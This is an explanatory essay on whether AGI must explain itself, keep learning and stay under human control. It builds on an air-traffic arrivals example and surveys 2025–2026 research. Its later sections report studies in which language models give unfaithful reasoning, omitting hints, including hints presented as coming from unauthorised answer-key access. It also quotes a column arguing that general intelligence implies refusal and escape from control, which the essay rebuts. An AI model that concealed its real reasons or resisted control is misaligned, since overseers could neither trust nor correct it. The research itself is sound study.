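# Explainability, self-learning and controllability as requirements for artificial general intelligence

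## What is being asked of a general AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks people can, without engineers having to rebuild it for each one. Narrow AI does a single job, such as recognising faces. People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, but notes that many people use the term for a system that can do every task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult.

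Many writers on AGI hold that for people to accept a capable system, it must also explain its outputs, keep learning by itself after release, and leave its results under human control. These requirements rest on human norms, the legal, moral and social rules and expectations by which people judge conduct. The wider aim is usually called alignment, which *Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes as making AI systems consistent with human norms and preferences.

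### An AI system at the arrivals desk

Suppose an AI system sequences the aircraft arriving at a busy airport. It works out the order in which they should land and the speeds, headings and altitudes that will bring them in one behind another. A human controller sits beside it, talks to the pilots and answers for the outcome. The rules they both work under can change from one day to the next. (Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, chose the same task for a study of what an AGI would need.)

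One morning the system delays a flight by six minutes. The controller wants to know why, and the system explains on screen that the aircraft ahead is a heavy one, its wake requires a larger gap, and the next gap of that size opens six minutes later. At noon a directive raises the minimum distance between aircraft on one approach from five nautical miles to six, and the system has to learn to space its arrivals by the new figure from then on. In the afternoon a pilot reports a sick passenger, and the controller uses her control over the system to override its proposal and move that flight to the front. She also uses that control to switch off its speed proposals, which she distrusts in gusty wind, while leaving the sequencing on.

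Several kinds of norms apply here. The separation minimum is a formal rule, and letting the sick passenger land first is a moral judgement. Others are professional norms that no directive spells out. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership in which controllers watched two AI programs manage a simulated section of airspace. One program kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would by then have left to its own navigation. The controllers criticised this as poor workmanship ("over controlling") rather than as dangerous. Procter and colleagues conclude that a program can behave transparently and safely and still fail to win trust if it falls short of how professionals think the job should be done.

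### What such a system is made of

Most general-purpose AI today uses neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions built from layers of simple connected units. The network takes in numbers (positions, speeds, wind), each layer transforms them and passes them on, and the last layer outputs numbers (a landing order). Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the output. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. During training, developers feed the network examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output.

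The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. They first train it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. They then fine-tune it for a particular purpose by training it further, which changes its weights again. The report gives the example of fine-tuning a general model on radiological images; a model for the arrivals desk might be fine-tuned on recordings of past traffic. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) compares fine-tuning to the specialist training that turns a person with a general education into an engineer or a lawyer.

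A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and a model that continues prompts well enough can answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. People use the model as one part of a larger system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software.

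ISO/IEC defines an agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Many current agents consist of a language model plus software that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps with little human help. One of those tools can be an external memory, which stores notes, rules or programs outside the weights, such as a file of the day's directives. The system can write to this memory and consult it later. Some agents contain no neural network, including the two in Project Bluebird. Hawk follows hand-written rules, and Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight plans.

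### Explaining one decision

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. Understanding the whole system would require far more, since it would mean knowing what all the weights do and how the system would behave on inputs nobody has tried yet. Nobody has that knowledge of large neural networks; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that their inner workings remain poorly understood.

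The controller at the arrivals desk can manage without it, just as she manages without a theory of her colleagues' brains. In the Bluebird sessions, for example, controllers could select any aircraft and the display marked the other aircraft that constrained its path. Hawk had marked one pair because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the closing speed was 12 knots, "basically nothing", and concluded from this single display, without reading Hawk's program, that it was overcautious about such cases.

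Showing controllers more information did not always help them. Falcon plans for all the affected aircraft together and can show every plan at once, which one controller found "a lot to interpret". *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers a simulated copy of UK airspace used to test AI agents, therefore calls for explanations whose level of detail suits the assessor's expertise and the time available. The Bluebird findings are preliminary because they rest on what controllers said aloud while watching a simulation. They show what people found intelligible, but not whether it helped anyone control traffic better.

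An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without naming what really influenced the output. The screen might show wake spacing as the reason for the six-minute delay when the deciding factor was a pattern in the training data that linked that airline with late departures from the gate. The controller would have no cause for suspicion, since wake spacing is a good reason to hold an aircraft back.

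### Learning that lasts

Self-learning means that a system keeps learning from its own experience after release, without its designers stepping in. Engineers also call it continual or lifelong learning. ISO/IEC defines it as incremental training during operation, which is a little narrow because a system can also store what it has learned in an external memory, without training.

The noon directive is easy to handle because somebody states the rule. It is harder to learn a pattern that nobody has told the system about, such as crews on one route slowing down early, so the gap behind them closes. A human controller picks this up in a few weeks, and a self-learning system would have to do the same.

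Learning within one conversation is easy to mistake for either of these. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the controller for a real flight around San Francisco Bay, giving them the pilot's recorded transmissions one at a time over 36 exchanges. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained a worked transcript of a different flight. With that example, the models gave replies closer to what the real controller had said, even though their weights had not changed.

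Earlier examples in a conversation can help a model, but they can also hurt it, because its own replies become part of the text it continues. In one run, a model had drifted into merely acknowledging the pilot. At the 24th exchange it answered "Roger" where the real controller had ended radar service and passed the flight on to Hayward, a nearby airport. When the experimenters replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it got the same exchange right. Both the useful example and the bad habit are lost when the conversation is closed.

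Hendrycks and colleagues use terms from psychology to distinguish a long prompt, which serves as working memory, from lasting learning, which needs long-term storage. They say a system without such storage suffers from a kind of "amnesia". They regard ever longer prompts as an inefficient workaround that fails on tasks lasting days or weeks. They note that even a system that scored 90% overall on their scale would be badly impaired if it scored zero on storage.

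When a controller at the arrivals desk types the six-mile rule into Tuesday's session, the system applies the rule that day. On Wednesday it goes back to five miles, unless it saved the rule in an external memory or further training worked the rule into its weights. Where the rule is stored also affects explainability and controllability, because anyone can read and delete a line in a file, but nobody can simply read off a change that training has spread across millions of weights.

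### Control over results

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, check, correct and stop a system, and so determine its results. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) takes its idea of control from engineering. Someone monitors the output, compares it with what they expected, and corrects any difference. Control points are the places on a system's interface where a person can do this, and they may be software functions or physical switches. The arrivals system has at least two, the command that overrides a landing order and the switch that turns off the speed proposals.

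A person can control an AI system's results without controlling how it produces them, and vice versa. When an air traffic controller moves a sick passenger's flight to the front of the landing order, she determines the result but doesn't change the network's weights, so the network may well propose its original order again in the same situation tomorrow. An engineer who fine-tunes the network changes every later proposal, but she cannot tell from the new weights which flight will land first on Thursday.

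A product can have a working switch for the speed function even if that function can't be turned off inside its neural network. The network may have no separate part that handles only speeds, so there may be nothing in it to turn off. The surrounding software can still withhold every speed proposal before it reaches the screen, so the controller no longer sees them, though the network still computes them.

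Under the standard vocabulary, a system can learn by itself and still be under control. ISO/IEC reserves the word "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or its intended field of use without outside intervention or oversight. A system that works under such outside constraint is "heteronomous". An arrivals system that ran unattended all night and taught itself how crews behave on a certain route would therefore not be autonomous, provided that people had set its task and could still intervene.

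### Two meanings of "required"

The claim that an AGI must explain itself, learn and stay controllable can mean two things. It can mean that these properties are part of general intelligence, so a system that lacks any of them is not an AGI. It can also mean that a system needs them before it may act among people. In that case, a system without them could still be an AGI, but it should not work at an arrivals desk, for example.

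Of the three requirements, learning has the strongest claim to being part of the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten equally weighted components, including long-term storage, which they describe as the capability to continually learn new information. Explanation and control are not among the ten. Mumuni and Mumuni find nearly unanimous agreement in the literature that an AGI learns autonomously and carries what it has learned over to later tasks.

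Writers disagree about whether explainability is part of general intelligence or a condition people place on a system. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) argues that it is part of general intelligence, because people who solve a hard problem can usually justify what they did, and anything with general intelligence should be able to do the same. The paper grants that people sometimes cannot, and then speak of instinct or intuition. That concession weakens the argument, because people who act on a hunch still count as intelligent. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also calls explainability a fundamental requirement, but because the people in charge need to understand a situation before they can intervene and correct the system. It advises choosing the more explainable model once performance is good enough. This advice presupposes that a model can perform well and still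 be hard to explain, so it treats explainability as a condition rather than a part of intelligence.

Control fits the first reading worst. *Bounded Alignment* argues that general intelligence and near-total human control are incompatible in principle, and that the most one can hope for is behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost always. This argument depends on taking living agents as the model of general intelligence, which not every definition does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, observes that definitions based on human cognitive tests leave out autonomous agency and do not settle whether answering prompts is enough. A system could meet such a definition without ever acting unprompted, and control would become a pressing question only when someone connected the system to the aircraft.

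The two readings need different kinds of evidence. Whether a property belongs to general intelligence is a question about minds and definitions, so the answer should be the same in an airport as in a chess club. Whether it is a condition for acting among people varies with the setting, because it depends on who gets hurt when the system is wrong, how quickly, and whether anyone can still correct the error. Few people mind if a chess program cannot explain its moves, but the same failing in a system that sequences arriving aircraft could be reason enough not to use it, however well it does the job.

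## Why explanation, learning and control are called necessary

The three requirements do not seem to come from a single founding text, and most writers argue for only one or two. Maciej Świechowski, in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, calls for explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues call for learning that lasts, as do Mumuni and Mumuni. *Human-controllable AI* argues for control, and for explanation as a means to it. Bieger and Thórisson come closest to calling for all three, and they derived their requirements by studying a job rather than by defining intelligence.

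### Requirements drawn from the arrivals desk

Software engineers usually write down what a program must do before they build it. Bieger and Thórisson thought AGI research needed a similar list. Most tests of general intelligence require a running system, and researchers often build systems that pass the test and can do little else. A list of requirements would let researchers judge a design before building it.

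The two researchers took their requirements from air traffic control, mainly from the sequencing of arrivals, to avoid arguing over the word "intelligence". They argue that because people already do this work, an AGI that can learn anything a human can must have whatever a machine needs to do it. They offer the list as a minimum and expect a true AGI to need more.

Air traffic controllers have spent a century refining their procedures to prevent every crash, a stricter standard than most industries set. They may therefore reject a system that outperforms people on average, because nobody can be sure it won't fail unexpectedly. Bieger and Thórisson conclude that automation has to be gradual, taking over one function at a time while a human keeps working alongside it. Because the rules can change daily, they also want a system that can learn new directives without programmers rewriting it each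 time.

The list has 19 requirements in four groups:

| Group | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Ways of learning | Learn from examples with the right answer attached, from data without feedback, from rewards, and from teaching (demonstrations, explanations, reading) |
| Cumulative learning | Learn several tasks, learn in real time, keep learning throughout its working life, build new knowledge on old, learn from very few examples |
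| Flexibility | Let users switch off single functions, know its own limits, cope with unfamiliar conditions, adapt to new specifications, take on new tasks through teaching alone, handle time, handle a varying number of inputs |
| Understandability | Express what it has learned in readable form, let people trace its decisions, consist of parts small enough to verify |

Self-learning falls here under cumulative learning. New knowledge must not erase old knowledge, but the system must also be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. Explanation appears as understandability, which is a moderate requirement. A controller should be able to trace a decision at a level that makes sense to her, even if some of the small steps remain opaque.

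The list includes control under flexibility, rather than in a group of its own, as three functions. Users must be able to turn off each task the system has learned, so they can decide how much of the work to automate. The controller who switched off the speed proposals used this kind of function. The system must also notify a human whenever it has little confidence in a decision, and it must adapt when people change the specifications. If the minimum separation rises, staff should be able to tell the system and have it comply almost immediately. Retraining one module would be a middling result, and retraining the whole system would be a failure. The list contains no emergency stop and no requirement that the system accept correction without resisting, presumably because a human controller sits beside it throughout.

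The argument that AGI must meet these requirements because they are needed at the arrivals desk is weaker than it looks. Human controllers are intelligent enough for the job without meeting all of the requirements. Nobody can read a controller's learned rules from her brain or verify them one by one. A supervisor can take speed control away from her, so in practice others can switch off some of her functions, but doing so doesn't switch off any part of her brain.

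Human air traffic controllers lack readable rules and verifiable parts, but airports let them work because there are other grounds for trust. Bieger and Thórisson name regulations, certification, regular evaluation and retraining, limits on working hours, and colleagues who notice odd behavior. In 2018 they observed that no AI system was yet subject to any of these safeguards, except perhaps the measurement of response times. Readable rules and verifiable parts therefore seem to be substitutes for assurances that machines lack, which would make them conditions for putting a system to work rather than parts of intelligence. This argument does not apply to the learning requirements, which human controllers do meet.

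### Eight designs judged on paper

Bieger and Thórisson then rated eight approaches to AI against the list. Without running any of the systems, they took a representative design for each approach and judged whether it met each requirement more or less as it stood, could be adapted to meet it with some effort, or neither.

Neural networks failed "virtually every" requirement. They could learn surprisingly complex tasks from large sets of examples, but they needed many passes over the data, and people could not interpret their internal activity. Nobody could add or adapt one part on its own. They also suffered from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, produced equally opaque behaviour. A hierarchical version divides the task into subtasks, and people can partly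 follow its decisions by seeing which subtask it selected, but somebody usually has to specify the subtasks beforehand.

Three of the approaches produce something a person can read. Decision trees are chains of questions, classifier systems evolve a set of if-then rules, and inductive programming infers a computer program from examples. Each has limits. In inductive programming, for example, a human programmer typically has to supply a large part of the program. None of these six approaches got even partial credit for learning throughout its working life, coping with unfamiliar conditions or growing through teaching alone.

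The other two, the experimental architectures NARS and AERA, got full marks on 18 of the 19 requirements and partial marks on traceability. Thórisson helped create AERA. The paper also acknowledges that both systems are highly complex and hard to use. Its ratings are best treated as one informed but not neutral opinion about plans, and they predate large language models. The pattern among the other six, in which the designs people could understand did not keep learning and the networks that learned the hardest tasks were opaque, has held up better as a description of the problem.

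### A verdict on deep learning, and what became of it

Świechowski reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by comparing deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, with what people can do. He gave five reasons why deep learning was not ready to lead to AGI. It needed huge amounts of data, whereas a child can recognise cats after seeing a few. It carried little over from one task to another. It matched patterns where a person would reason. For example, a person shown a photograph of a lunar crater might notice the time printed in the corner, work out where the sun stood, and tell from the shadows whether the ground is hollow or raised. Networks also could not explain their reasoning, and specially prepared images easily fooled them.

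Much of this is now out of date. When Świechowski wrote, GPT-3 was among the largest networks in existence, and he considered research on single networks that learn many different tasks to be at an early stage. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) scored 0 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 7. According to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

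The change is also visible in ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules and goal of a game it has never seen, without instructions. People solve essentially all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% earlier in 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, 99.9% on a version that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers disagree that the score proves this, because the games are closed puzzles and the real world is open-ended.

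Świechowski's complaint about explanation has held up better. The tools of 2022 could, for example, rank the inputs that mattered most to an output, but he thought this was of limited use because networks do not work with concepts that people can read. Language models have since made it easy to get a plain-language reason for almost any answer. That reason may not be the one that influenced the answer, and his comparison with people doesn't settle whether it is.

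### Memory in the definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten components on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The same model inspired how Bieger and Thórisson arranged their requirements. But only the 2018 list includes readable rules and functions that users can switch off, because those two requirements came from the airport.

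Lasting learning is still a criterion under the changed method, where it carries 10 of the 100 points, divided among three kinds of memory. Four points are for making associations, for example by formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts, and their overall scores were 27% and 57%. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only those two models.

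Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which describes current models as "frozen" after training. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, but they expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the article saying that newer models had made him more confident. A model with no lasting memory cannot score above 90%, so his forecast depends on progress in memory.

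Adding up points may make the gap look smaller than it is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever its total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages in which strengths do not make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0 has an ordinary average of 90 but a geometric mean of 0. Measurement cannot settle which average is right, because the choice depends on the disputed question of whether other abilities can compensate for having no memory.

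Memory has improved since GPT-5 scored zero, mostly through changes outside the model's weights. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes an external memory that scored between 92.2% and 95.6% with eight different language models on LongMemEval, a test of recall from long conversation histories. The choice of model therefore made little difference. LongMemEval is narrower than the test GPT-5 failed, and a system can recall a conversation without getting better at its work.

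Keeping notes can make a model perform worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without software that gave them a memory. None did better with it, and six did worse; Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The paper's explanation is that mid-range models could use the notes, but not efficiently. Stronger models may not have this problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept a searchable store as a full solution. They think looking things up hides the lack of a memory built from experience, and they suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights during use.

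### The case for explanation

Świechowski makes explanation part of general intelligence because people can usually justify what they do. The best objection is that people often misreport their own reasons. Psychologists have found that people will sincerely give a sensible motive for a choice that had a different cause. An air traffic controller who holds an aircraft back on a hunch may later say, and believe, that the reason was wake turbulence. If people are the model of general intelligence, then general intelligence cannot require a faithful account of one's own reasoning.

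A defender of the requirement can reply that a justification does not have to describe what caused the decision. An air traffic controller who delays an aircraft might say, "The aircraft ahead is heavy, so the gap must be larger." That is a good reason whatever went on in her head, and her colleagues can check it against the rules. This reply saves the argument but makes the requirement much easier to meet. Language models already produce such justifications, so the requirement no longer counts against deep learning in the way Świechowski intended.

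A better argument for the same conclusion uses a test from Bakshi (2026), *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only example available, so it is easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. He therefore counts a property as necessary only if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains. Explaining meets this test because it is a large part of people's mental work. Controllers train juniors, hand over to the next shift and give evidence at inquiries. A system that could do none of this would be unable to do many of the cognitive tasks people can do. But the test only requires a system to explain things about as well as people do, and people are sometimes wrong about themselves, so a system with unfaithful explanations could still pass.

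The case for faithful explanation has to rest on the other reading, that explanation is a condition for acting among people. Bieger and Thórisson observe that when a self-driving car has an accident, people will always want to know what happened, if only so that this car and others of its type can learn from it. An explanation that is merely plausible doesn't help with that. If the arrivals system let two aircraft get too close and gave wind as the cause when it had misjudged a speed, engineers would repair the wrong thing and every copy of the system would keep the fault.

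Machines are held to a higher standard of explanation than human airport controllers, who may misreport their reasons, because the humans are already certified and supervised and share common sense with the people around them. As long as a machine has no equivalent safeguards, people have to rely more on its explanations. The requirement is therefore a matter of degree, and a system with a long, clean record and thorough outside testing could reasonably get by with less explanation than a new one.

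### The case for learning

A general system has to handle tasks its designers did not foresee, so it has to work out how to do them itself. If it forgets every solution, it must start from nothing each time. On this argument, the ability to learn and retain solutions is part of what "general" means.

One objection to requiring learning is that enough ability may make up for a lack of memory. OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", does not mention learning. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this standard. For example, he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew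 of no public instructions for this, but the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first attempt.

Mumuni and Mumuni describe an AGI as able to do diverse tasks without additional training, but also as accumulating information for later use. These descriptions are consistent only if the AGI can accumulate information without further training, for instance by storing it in an external memory.

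The strongest reply to the objection is that a fixed model may be general today and not next year. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general means nothing until one has specified four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. One way to write such a standard is

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

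where Π is the system's performance on a task drawn at random from the mix, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of tasks it may fail. Suppose δ is 5%, and the system fails on 4.9% of what it meets, all of it in one rare kind of weather. If that weather becomes slightly more common, the system drops below the standard although nothing inside it has changed. Majumdar calls a group of tasks like this a cliff set, and proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can be enough to undo a claim to AGI.

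A fixed model could still avoid this if its margin were large and the world changed slowly. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how far ability alone can go. It reached 62.7% on unfamiliar games even when the test removed its reasoning after every move, and came close to a perfect score when it could keep that reasoning. But this was memory within a game, not learning from one week to the next. *Continual Learning*, a response to Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A more capable robot would have the same problem, because its earlier training could not include what happened in that house last week.

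On the second reading, learning is a condition for letting the system work, but the case for this is weaker than it first appears. A system that keeps using a five-mile minimum after the minimum has risen to six is dangerous, but this shows only that the system must adopt new rules it is given. Bieger and Thórisson themselves list adaptation to new specifications separately from learning throughout the system's working life. Staff could meet the need to adapt to new specifications by editing a file, without the system learning anything by itself.

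Self-learning becomes necessary when conditions change without notice, as when crews on one route start slowing down early. Even then, engineers could collect the data and release an updated model every few months. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the pattern changes and how much harm an outdated system can do before the next update. The wait might be too long at a busy airport, while a system that catalogues library books could probably go without updates for years.

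### The case for control

It is hard to argue that being under control makes a system more intelligent. But one of Bieger and Thórisson's three control functions, knowing when a task is beyond one's abilities and calling for help, is arguably part of intelligence, because it is a mental skill that good controllers have and poor ones lack. An off switch gives someone authority over the system but does not make it more intelligent.

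The Hornet, a business newsletter, brings norms into the definition in another way. It sets four thresholds for AGI: reasoning, acting in the world, having an inner life, and meeting social, cultural and moral expectations. It considers the first met. Good behaviour is also different from control, since a person of excellent character may refuse an order and a badly behaved machine may have a working off switch.

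Some critics argue that control and general intelligence are incompatible. In *Money for nothing*, an opinion column written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Buck (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a toddler who escapes from a high chair when served vegetables. The toddler has chosen a goal, made a plan and beaten a better-equipped opponent. Buck argues that general intelligence implies agency and that agency implies interests, and concludes that a mind that cannot want or refuse anything is only "general labour".

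Buck's argument depends on a definition of AGI that others reject. Hendrycks and colleagues do not require an AGI to want anything. They treat an AI that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence as a separate category, which might arrive before or after AGI. Świechowski deliberately left motivation out of his comparison. Nobody has shown that an AI with broad abilities must also have wants, so the first step of Buck's argument is an assumption.

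Even if he is right, control does not require a mind that cannot refuse. Human controllers have goals of their own, yet they work under directives, accept correction and stop work when a supervisor relieves them, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for control as a condition of use, because people would most need to be able to stop a capable system with aims of its own. It does raise a moral difficulty that an ordinary machine would not, because if the system really had interests, the people who controlled it would owe it some justification.

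The positive argument for control is that people are responsible for what happens at the airport but cannot establish in advance that the system will always act well. Majumdar proves a mathematical version of this limit for general ability. No computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it meets a given standard of AGI, and a system cannot reliably certify itself either. The theorem still allows strong evidence about one particular system, and a simple enough program may allow a complete proof. But for a large neural network that keeps meeting new situations, testing will leave some failures undiscovered, so somebody has to be able to notice them and step in.

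That argument requires that people be able to correct and stop the system, but not that the system obey every instruction. An aircraft arrivals system that did whatever anyone typed would put two aircraft too close together if a tired controller asked it to. A better system would refuse, tell her why, and let her switch it off and space the aircraft herself.

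## How an AI system explains its outputs

If an air traffic arrivals system refuses a controller's instruction and gives a reason, that reason can come from a record of the rules the system followed, scores for how much each input mattered, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, or measurements of the activity inside a neural network. Any of these could produce the explanation "The aircraft ahead is heavy, so this flight must wait." But they go wrong in different ways, so it matters which one the explanation came from.

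### Four sources of explanation

A program built from explicit rules, such as Hawk in Project Bluebird, can list the rules it applied. Its trace for a delayed aircraft might show that the aircraft ahead is heavy, that heavy aircraft require a larger gap, and that the next such gap opens in six minutes. The trace is faithful because those rules did produce the delay, but it doesn't justify the rules. A controller who asked why heavy aircraft require a larger gap would get no answer unless a programmer had written one in. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes this problem in expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules and typically put those rules into words without justifying them.

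Scoring methods explain a neural network's output by measuring how it responds when the inputs change, because the network has no list of rules to print. They run the network on one case and many altered versions of it, then give each input a score. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's outputs on the altered versions. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the output.

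Such scores can hide how inputs work together. Suppose one system delays a flight by six minutes only when there is fog and a heavy aircraft ahead, while another adds three minutes for each. When both factors are present, SHAP assigns three minutes to each factor in both systems. In the first system, whichever factor is added second accounts for all six minutes, so each factor averages three over the two orders. If the fog lifts, the first system drops the delay and the second still imposes three minutes, but a controller could not tell from the scores which would happen. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) cites mathematical proofs of other limits on such scores.

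Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the written reasoning can be part of how the model reaches its answer. It can also be a justification for an answer the network had already reached. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) takes this distinction from Emmons and colleagues. Some of the reasoning has to appear in the text when a problem is too hard for the network to solve in a single pass, but the real reason may not appear when the problem is easy enough to solve that way.

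The fourth source is the network's activations, the numbers that its units compute while it processes an input. Sparse autoencoders break these down into features, each with a short description such as "heavy aircraft". Natural-language autoencoders turn the activations into free-form text, and activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about them. These methods may show that "heavy aircraft" and the name of an airline were both active when the network chose the delay, but not which one caused that choice.

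### Changing the input to check the explanation

It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a true account of the model's reasoning to compare it with. A counterfactual test needs no such account. The tester removes the feature that the explanation cites, keeps everything else the same, reruns the system and checks whether the output changes.

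Suppose the arrivals system adds up points for each flight and delays any flight that reaches four. It adds one point if there is a heavy aircraft ahead, and four if the flight belongs to an airline that the system has learned to link with late departures. A flight from that airline arrives behind a heavy aircraft, and the screen shows the heavy aircraft as the reason for the delay.

| Case | Points for heavy aircraft | Points for airline | Total | Result |
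|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual flight | 1 | 4 | 5 | Delay |
| Same flight, light aircraft ahead | 0 | 4 | 4 | Delay |
| Same position, different airline | 1 | 0 | 1 | No delay |

The explanation is plausible, and the heavy aircraft did contribute a point, but the explanation fails the test because the delay remains when the aircraft is removed. But changing one feature at a time is not always enough. If the heavy aircraft were also worth four points, the total would be eight, and the delay would remain if either factor were removed alone. Both factors would fail the test even though together they fully account for the delay. A careful tester therefore also removes features in combination.

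*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when the same prompt is run again, so testers have to repeat each run many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore compared rates. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short program containing a function, randomNum(10, 2), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses, which supported the explanation that the names had misled the model.

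Karvonen and colleagues automated thousands of such investigations to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better when it could also consult an activation oracle or one of the two kinds of autoencoder. The tools usually detected both the feature in question and the behaviour, but rarely a link between them. The output of natural-language autoencoders included one for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Such tools seem better at revealing that something is odd than at explaining an ordinary output. They have helped researchers find quirks that others had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such quirks show up as content that doesn't belong in the conversation.

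A more forgiving version of the test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answers to 7,000 slightly different cases, with and without the explanations. The measure was

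gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative but left most of the errors.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

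### How often written reasoning omits the cause

Many experiments on written reasoning start from a known cause of the model's answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

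Young ran a larger version of the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

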